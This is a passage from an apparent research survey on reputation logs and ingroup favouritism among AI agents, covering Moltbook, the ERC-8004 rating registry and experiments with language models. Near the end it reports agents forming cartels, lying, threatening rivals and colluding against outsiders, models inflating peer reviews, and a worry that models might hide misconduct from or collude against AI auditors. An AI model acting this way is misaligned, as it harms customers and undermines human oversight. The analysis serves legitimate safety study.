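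Karma might instead affect how other agents treat its holder. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that agents with more karma have more followers (a correlation of 0.43) and interprets this as trust. De Marzo and colleagues find a similar correlation, 0.48, between an author's karma and the upvotes on a post. But karma is the sum of past votes, so an agent that regularly writes popular posts will have high karma, many followers and many upvotes even if nobody looks at its score. The site's operators could test whether seeing the score has an effect of its own by hiding the karma of randomly chosen agents.

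Agents do not seem to have developed a shared idea of whom to admire from the score. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential agents or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The lack of comments is weak evidence because so many posts on the site go unanswered. But the agents at the centre of the discussion also changed from day to day, so no lasting group of leaders had formed.

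### Other sources of the same patterns

A pattern in agents' behaviour on Moltbook may have nothing to do with how they treated each other, because people write each agent's instructions and can also post through its account. The site could not verify that an account was acting on its own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Feng and colleagues mention Ning Li's study *The Moltbook Illusion*, which used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes.

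De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to be directing each interaction. This is convincing, but an owner can still influence thousands of posts with a single instruction. If one person gives the same instructions to 88 agents, their posts will look alike from the start, and researchers using a clustering program may mistake that similarity for a community's shared format. Reused text is common. In Feng and colleagues' data, 30% of posts have a title that appears at least three times.

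Researchers could partly test this with existing data. Feng and colleagues' dataset identifies the owner's account on the social network X for 35% of agents. A format shared by agents with many different owners would be better evidence of a convention than one shared by a single owner's agents. Comparing owners would also show how many different people had agents that complained about the token posts.

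The influence of training is harder to rule out, since an agent placed on a site that looks like Reddit may write as Reddit's users do and object to the same things. Copying is another possible explanation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, show that agents on a public wiki adopted names and wordings roughly in proportion to how often they had already seen them. Such copying requires no approval or disapproval.

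### Ratings in a public registry

The ERC-8004 log resembles the logs in the simulations more closely than karma does, because its ratings are supposed to help agents decide whom to deal with. The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, the reputation registry stores the ratings, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three blockchains they studied, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out for lack of meaningful data.

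Reviewers do not have to show that they have ever dealt with the agent they rate. They can attach proof of a payment or a completed task, but the registry neither requires nor checks such proof. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' figures up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
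| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Ratings from reviewers flagged as coordinated | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 16% | 78% | 87% |

Many of the ratings cannot be based on a customer's experience. Reviewers on Base rated 28,592 agents, but only about 7,600 agents there had a valid file listing a service, so at least seven in ten of the rated agents lacked such a file. Only 6% of Base reviewers had made any transfer of the type customers typically use to pay agents.

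To identify coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source does not prove a single owner, because strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also have one. But the largest groups also behaved like automated programs, moving through long lists of agents and giving them the same few scores with the same tags. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

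Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores, so it is unclear how much harm the false ratings have done.

Scores are easy to move because the registry's own summary is a plain average and reviewers may enter almost any number. If an agent has nine ratings that average 90, a tenth rating of −310 lowers its average to 50. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. On Base, pushing an agent's score past 90 typically cost about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments.

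Honest ratings are also hard to interpret. Under the tag "review", some reviewers on Ethereum used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, so a 5 could be the best rating or close to the worst. Other tags record revenue in dollars or whether a service could be reached. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores were not significantly correlated across blockchains, which suggests that scores depend more on who rated the agent than on how it behaved.

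The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this. The standard's summary function requires readers to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to count, and other services are left to work out which reviewers deserve trust. According to Xiong and colleagues, no such layer of trusted reviewers exists yet. If readers choose different lists, their assessments will be private even though the log is public, and in theory some of the best assessment rules fail under those conditions.

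Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median instead of an average. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but it fails when about half of the ratings are false, and flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain. Their proposal to require proof of a payment or task would probably help more. An owner could still pay its own agent through a second account and get the money back, so Xiong and colleagues also suggest a deposit that reviewers would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating.

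## Evidence on norms that favour insiders over outsiders

If a reputation log records only how members treat one another, it can support an unfair norm even when its entries are honest. A member would keep its good standing after harming or refusing to help an outsider, such as an agent from another platform, a newcomer or a person.

Suppose A, B, C and D belong to a larger group that keeps a log, and one recipient in five is an outsider. As before, the donor of a gift gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5. A member that refuses only outsiders saves an average of 0.2 points each time it is the donor, while outsiders lose an average of 1.0, for a net loss of 0.8. The log doesn't record these refusals, so other members have no reason to treat the refuser differently.

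Members gain by refusing to give to outsiders only as long as outsiders keep giving to them. If outsiders refuse in return, each member loses 1.0 point for every 0.2 it saves. But a single member's refusal barely affects how outsiders treat the group, so each member still does better by refusing.

A log can also enforce favouritism. Under stern judging, an agent that gives to someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself. If the log lists all outsiders as bad, a member that gives to one loses 1 point and then misses its next gift if the donor is a fellow member. At γ = 0.9, the average loss from the missed gift is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6 points.

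### When favouritism is stable

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, worked out which norms that favour insiders can last. The model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, whose members play the donation game within and across groups. Players know the individual reputation of each member of their own group but judge outsiders by a single reputation shared by the outsider's whole group. This assumption would be natural for agents if each group kept its own log.

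A norm in this model has three parts: how a group judges its members' conduct towards each other, how it judges their conduct towards outsiders, and how other groups judge that conduct towards outsiders. A group can therefore have a double standard, such as condemning a member who refuses to help a good member but approving of one who refuses to help a good outsider.

Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy. In the main analysis, 270 combinations (not counting mirror images) were stable and led members to always help each other. Members always helped outsiders in 18 of these, helped them half the time in 12, and never helped them in the remaining 240. The counts show that cooperation within a group does little to make it treat outsiders fairly, but not that favouritism is the most likely outcome, since the model does not cover how a group arrives at its norm.

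The main condition for stability is *br* > *c*, where *r* is the share of meetings that take place within the group. A player with a bad personal reputation misses gifts only from its own group, because other groups don't know about it, so refusing to help saves *c* and loses *br*. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and four in five meetings inside the group, *br* is 4 and the condition holds. Favouritism can therefore be stable even though it leaves every group poorer. A player earns 3.2 points for each pair of turns (one as donor and one as recipient) if everyone helps only insiders, compared with 4.0 if everyone helps everyone.

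Favouritism towards insiders can arise without a double standard. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, assume that every group judges insiders and outsiders by the same rule. Each group has one observer, whose verdicts all its members share, and the observers make mistakes independently. The table gives the results for an error rate of 1% when four in five meetings take place within a group.

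| Rule | How often members help insiders | How often members help outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 98% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

The bias arises because groups disagree about reputations, as individual agents do when each keeps its own list. Under stern judging, these disagreements accumulate until an outsider's reputation is as likely to be bad as good. Members who help only those with good reputations then favour insiders without intending to.

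Simple standing is fairer than stern judging but less stable. When one meeting in five is with an outsider, it holds only if *b*/*c* is below 5, and the example is exactly at that limit. Above the limit, agents do better by giving to everyone, because they avoid justified refusals that other groups would misread. Stern judging has no upper limit on *b*/*c* in this case.

Even if each platform keeps an honest log, agents on different platforms could therefore come to distrust one another, especially if they run on a model like Llama 3.3 70B, whose verdicts resemble stern judging. A single log shared by all the platforms would remove this source of bias, but agents could still judge insiders and outsiders by different standards.

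### Why people favour their own group

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi explained human favouritism in much the same way. Under his theory of bounded generalised reciprocity, as described in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, people trust fellow group members in general to cooperate, want a cooperative reputation within the group, and expect help in return from the group but not necessarily from the person they helped. They favour insiders because they expect the rewards of a good reputation to come from within the group.

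Yamagishi and Mifune tested this with a game in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports that givers favoured their own group when both players knew each other's group. The bias disappeared when the recipient did not know the giver's group. If givers had simply liked their own group better, they should have favoured it in both cases.

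Masuda cites two further experiments that fit this account. A picture resembling eyes made people more generous to members of their own group but not to outsiders. In Papua New Guinea, people punished a member of their own group more heavily for mistreating a fellow member than for mistreating an outsider. A reputation log that omits outsiders would reproduce this double standard among language-model agents.

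### Newcomers and cheap names

If agents can easily change names, members have good reason to distrust newcomers, since an agent can refuse to give and then return under a new name before its next turn to receive. To prevent this, members have to refuse newcomers often enough to make a new name unattractive. If *q* is the probability that a newcomer misses its first gift, the condition is γ*qb* ≥ *c*. At γ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 22%, so an honest newcomer loses at least 1.1 points on average. If the log excuses every refusal to a newcomer, members save a point by refusing every time, and the newcomer loses all 5.

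Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that the loss from distrusting newcomers is hard to avoid. In their model, players in a large population meet at random, stay for a limited time, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names. No equilibrium produces much more cooperation than the one described earlier, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment. Distrust of newcomers can therefore persist even when everyone knows that most of them are honest.

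Friedman and Resnick discuss alternatives to mistreating newcomers. One is an entry fee, which would let members trust newcomers but exclude those who can't earn enough to cover it. Another is to give each participant a free name that they can never replace. Either would suit a registry of agents better than routinely mistreating newcomers, but irreplaceable names require some way to tell whether two agents have the same owner.

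*Tempting the Agent* points out that a good reputation also makes betrayal more profitable. Clients entrust more business to an agent with a long and favourable record, so it can take more from them at once and then start again under another name. In the donation game with γ = 0.9, a permanently excluded donor loses about 19.4 points in future payoffs, so the threat of exclusion cannot deter a theft worth 20 points. A deposit that the agent loses for misconduct could make up the difference, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

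Another design, *AgentValve* (2026), limits how much trust any newcomer can obtain. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and payments depend on the trust that reaches a provider through this network. An owner who creates a thousand fake agents gains little, because honest agents have extended only a limited amount of trust to the whole group. An honest newcomer with no connections also struggles to obtain trust.

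### Group labels in experiments with language models

Psychologists study favouritism with minimal groups, which they form arbitrarily, such as by coin toss. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents into two such groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group. When the experimenters described the other group as human, the bias disappeared.

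The agents in that test had no points at stake. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found no published minimal-group study of language models in which they did, and showed that leaving out this stake greatly exaggerates the effect of a group label. Out of 10 points, GPT-4.1 Mini gave its own group 6.2 more than the other group when it could keep none for itself, but 1.8 more when it could keep some.

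Chen then tested whether agents learn favouritism from others' behaviour. Agents read an invented history of ten rounds in which members of two meaningless groups divided points. They then divided ten points between a familiar member of each group and could also keep some. The table shows how many more points the insider received than the outsider. A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

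| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other | This insider had been stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most of the 18 models closely followed the pattern in the history even when it favoured the other group, so a fixed loyalty to their own side cannot explain the result. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards insiders, perhaps because its training made it reluctant to favour its own side.

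How a group starts can strongly affect whether it favours insiders. When GPT-6 Astra agents played real rounds with each other, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies and never developed a bias. But the same model favoured insiders by 5.6 points after reading about groups that favoured theirs. A newcomer that reads a log full of favouritism might likewise start to favour insiders.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what their group does, but for some models repayment explains the results equally well. Each agent's history covered only its own dealings, so an agent whose group had favoured its members had also received more from insiders. When GPT-4.1 saw only its own past gifts, it still favoured insiders by 5.4 points, which repayment cannot explain. GPT-6 Astra's bias fell to 0.2 points in that test but was 5.0 when it saw only what others had done, so it may have been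 returning favours rather than conforming.

In the version with live rounds, a plainer prompt eliminated the effect of history for GPT-4.1 Mini, but the effect held under every wording in nine stronger models. Most models in these rounds also favoured strangers who carried their group's label.

Labels can affect whom agents believe as well as whom they reward. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models the answers of seven peers who had all chosen the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, humans were an exception, since labelling the peers as human did not significantly reduce the models' trust in them. Asking the models to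 reason step by step removed most of the bias.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on a member to remove. When labels showed each agent's model family, the agents split into factions along those lines, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the experimenters had shuffled them. However, the agents had almost nothing else to base a choice on, so they may have used the labels because they needed a way to coordinate, not because they preferred their own kind.

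A small bias in individual agents may also grow through interaction. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 simple learners that come to trust those they agree with. A biased learner overestimates how much it agrees with its own group and underestimates how much it agrees with the other. Depending on how strong and how common this bias was, the population split into camps that either matched the group labels or were unrelated to them. When the bias was very strong, trust depended on the group labels, whatever opinions the learners held. The learners were not language models, although a language model changed its opinions and trust in roughly the way their learning rule predicts.

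None of these experiments used a shared reputation log. Chen's came closest, but each agent saw only its own dealings and knew of no public record that would affect how others treated it. The experiments show that agents can acquire a bias from labels and past behaviour, but they don't show that agents favour insiders because only insiders' opinions count.

An experimenter could test whether reputation drives favouritism by adding outsiders to ALIGN. In some groups, the log would record how members treat everyone, and in others only how they treat each other. If reputation does drive favouritism, agents should refuse outsiders more often in the groups where those refusals go unrecorded. The experimenter could also use Yamagishi and Mifune's method of hiding the donor's group from the recipient.

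### Preference for model-written text and inflated reviews

Models may also favour other models when no label shows who wrote a text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between items such as products, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the model-described item more often than human judges did. A seller that uses a model to write its advertisements could therefore gain an advantage with agents that shop for people.

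This preference need not involve loyalty to other models. Del Giudice and colleagues cite research suggesting that models judging text favour writing they find predictable, whoever produced it. But a human seller is at the same disadvantage whatever the cause.

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models inflated their reviews of other models. If agents did this in a reputation log, people could not rely on it to tell good agents from bad ones. The log would show a consensus even if each agent inflated its reviews independently.

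Neither study involved a shared reputation log, so they don't show whether agents would keep inflating reviews if other agents could check them and hold errors against the writer. In theory, that depends on who checks, because agents that benefit from one another's inflated reviews have little reason to expose them.

### Exclusion for conduct and exclusion for membership

Some exclusion is necessary because, as Wolitzky's survey explains, a few members who always defect can ruin cooperation in a large anonymous population. ALIGN's agents mostly refused to help a planted defector, and RepuNet's agents cut their links to exploiters. In both cases the agents were responding to the excluded agent's past behaviour.

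*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that markets for AI agents rapidly block any agent that breaches trust, for instance by revoking its credentials and freezing its deposit. It also proposes tying each agent's identity to its owner's verified legal identity, so that an owner could not escape the consequences by creating another agent. This would also reduce the need to distrust newcomers, but it would shut out anyone who cannot or will not prove who they are.

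Unlike an agent excluded for its record, an agent excluded for its group membership can do nothing to restore its standing. An observer can tell the two kinds of exclusion apart by changing an agent's record while keeping its label, or the reverse. The last column of Chen's table comes from such a test. When the labels were hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models sided with a generous outsider over a stingy insider, while the four smallest sided with the insider. GPT-4.1 went back to slightly favouring the insider when the labels were visible.

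Agents may also judge the same offence differently depending on whether the offender belongs to their group. When Chen showed agents a cheat from their own group and one from another group, several of the smaller models and o3 gave the insider 1 to 4.3 more points. On 11 of the 15 models, agents gave an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1, even though the newcomer had done nothing wrong. Chen points out that the agents were not hostile to newcomers, who simply had no record, but the effect on a newcomer that needs the points is the same.

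Fairness among members can make a group less fair to outsiders. In another of Chen's experiments, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. When nobody responded, GPT-5.6 Terra agents later favoured their group by 2.3 points. The figure was 6.1 when the offenders apologised, 6.9 when they returned the points and 9.3 when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. If agents reliably use a log to condemn wrongs between members, they may therefore strengthen both the group's cooperation and its favouritism.

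### Cooperation at the expense of customers

Cooperation among agents benefits everyone only if it does not harm outsiders. Suppose four agents sell the same product and agree to keep its price high. When one seller keeps to the agreement, it loses 1 point in sales, the other three gain 5 points in total, and customers lose 6. The sellers gain 4 points as a group, but the combined total for sellers and customers falls by 2.

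For the sellers, keeping the price high is a donation game. If sellers are the only ones who can write in the log, they will praise those who keep the price high and condemn those who offer discounts. They expect one another to comply and to disapprove of breaches, so their cartel meets Bicchieri's definition of a norm. An observer who had only the log would see honest reports and generous members, and would not discover the harm without looking at what customers paid.

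*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude formed illegal cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. The behaviour therefore came from the agents' training. Anderson does not mention a reputation log.

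In July 2026, OpenAI agents sharing a message board helped one another at the expense of an outside company. Nothing in Anderson's account suggests that the agents rated each other's conduct or lost standing if they declined to help, so this is not evidence about reputation. Some agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue, so a descriptive norm may have contributed. But the help was also useful to agents that were stuck on their own tasks, and OpenAI believes that training the agents to work under other agents had made them more deferential.

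Anderson argues that developers face a difficult balance, because training agents to cooperate may encourage collusion and training them to compete may encourage exploitation. Reputation alone does not resolve this. It gives agents a reason to please whoever can affect their standing, and when only agents write the log, that group excludes customers and the people the agents work for.

### Possible remedies

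The most direct remedy is to include how members treat outsiders in their reputations. In the example with γ = 0.9, a member that refused an outsider would save 1 point but lose an average of 3.6 points if other members held the refusal against it, so the rule could be stable. Masuda finds that if groups judge their members' conduct towards insiders and outsiders by the same rule, norms under which members never help outsiders are no longer stable. Members may still refuse outsiders half the time if other groups judge by a poor rule, such as image scoring. If everyone uses simple standing or stern judging throughout, only full cooperation is stable.

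Instructing agents to be kinder to outsiders would not be enough. Masuda shows that no single norm in the model supports both favouritism and full cooperation, so agents that changed their behaviour while the norm stayed the same would be worse off. A group also has little reason to adopt a fairer norm unless outsiders can withhold help in return. People who depend on agents but have nothing the agents need would have no help to withhold, so the platform's operator would have to impose the fairer norm.

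A log can also count how agents treat outsiders only if someone reports it. In ALIGN, only the recipient sees what the donor did, so a refusal would go unrecorded if the recipient were an outsider who could not write in the log. But letting everyone write in the log encourages false reports, as the many fake reviewers on ERC-8004 show. Xiong and colleagues recommend extending the standard's ban on reviewing one's own agent to accounts funded by the same source, and capping how much each cluster of such accounts can affect a score.

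Readers may also dismiss what outsiders write. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, when a majority from a model's own group gave a wrong answer, the model adopted it more often if an outsider gave the correct answer (21.4% of the time) than if nobody disagreed (16.7%). Hiding the writer's group might prevent this. Del Giudice and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which agents do not see which models the others run on, but the system keeps that information so that someone can be held accountable.

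Appeals, expiry dates and human audits have less evidence to support them, and the case for each is mainly theoretical. Appeals matter most when punishment lasts a long time. Under simple standing, a falsely accused agent loses one gift and can regain its standing at its next turn. But if blocking is fast and permanent, a false report that costs a few cents to file could end an agent's business, so the agent needs a way to contest the report before the block becomes final.

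Who judges an appeal also matters. Agents from the accuser's group might be lenient towards the accuser, and agents running on the same model as the accuser might make the same mistakes. The verdict could also strongly influence other agents. When the rest of a group excused a member's cheating in Chen's experiment, the share of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 agents that paid to dissociate themselves from the cheat fell by 56 to 81 percentage points. A biased verdict that excuses misconduct could therefore sway other agents as much as a fair one that corrects an error.

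Letting old entries expire would let offenders recover their standing and stop established members from relying on past good deeds. How long entries should last depends on how often offences are detected. If every refusal appears in the log, an agent that refuses loses 4.5 points from one missed gift at γ = 0.9, which is more than enough to deter it, since refusing saves only 1 point. If only one refusal in ten appears, the expected loss from one missed gift is 0.45, so the entry has to last for three missed gifts to raise the expected loss above 1 point, to 1.1. Short-lived entries also suit small offences better than large thefts, which a deposit would be better at deterring.

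A human audit could catch harm that no agent has a reason to report, such as a cartel that all the sellers support. Auditors would have to check what happened to customers and other outsiders, since the log might show nothing wrong, but they could check just a sample. If a member saves 1 point by refusing an outsider and loses 3.6 points when an auditor records the refusal, checking 28% of such meetings is enough to deter refusals. With a penalty of 20 points, checking 5% is enough.

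Using another language model as the auditor would be cheaper, but Anderson doubts it would solve the problem. If harmful behaviour earns high rewards in training, models may learn to hide it or to collude with one another against the auditor. People are slower and can also be deceived, but they are among the outsiders the agents' norms might otherwise leave out.
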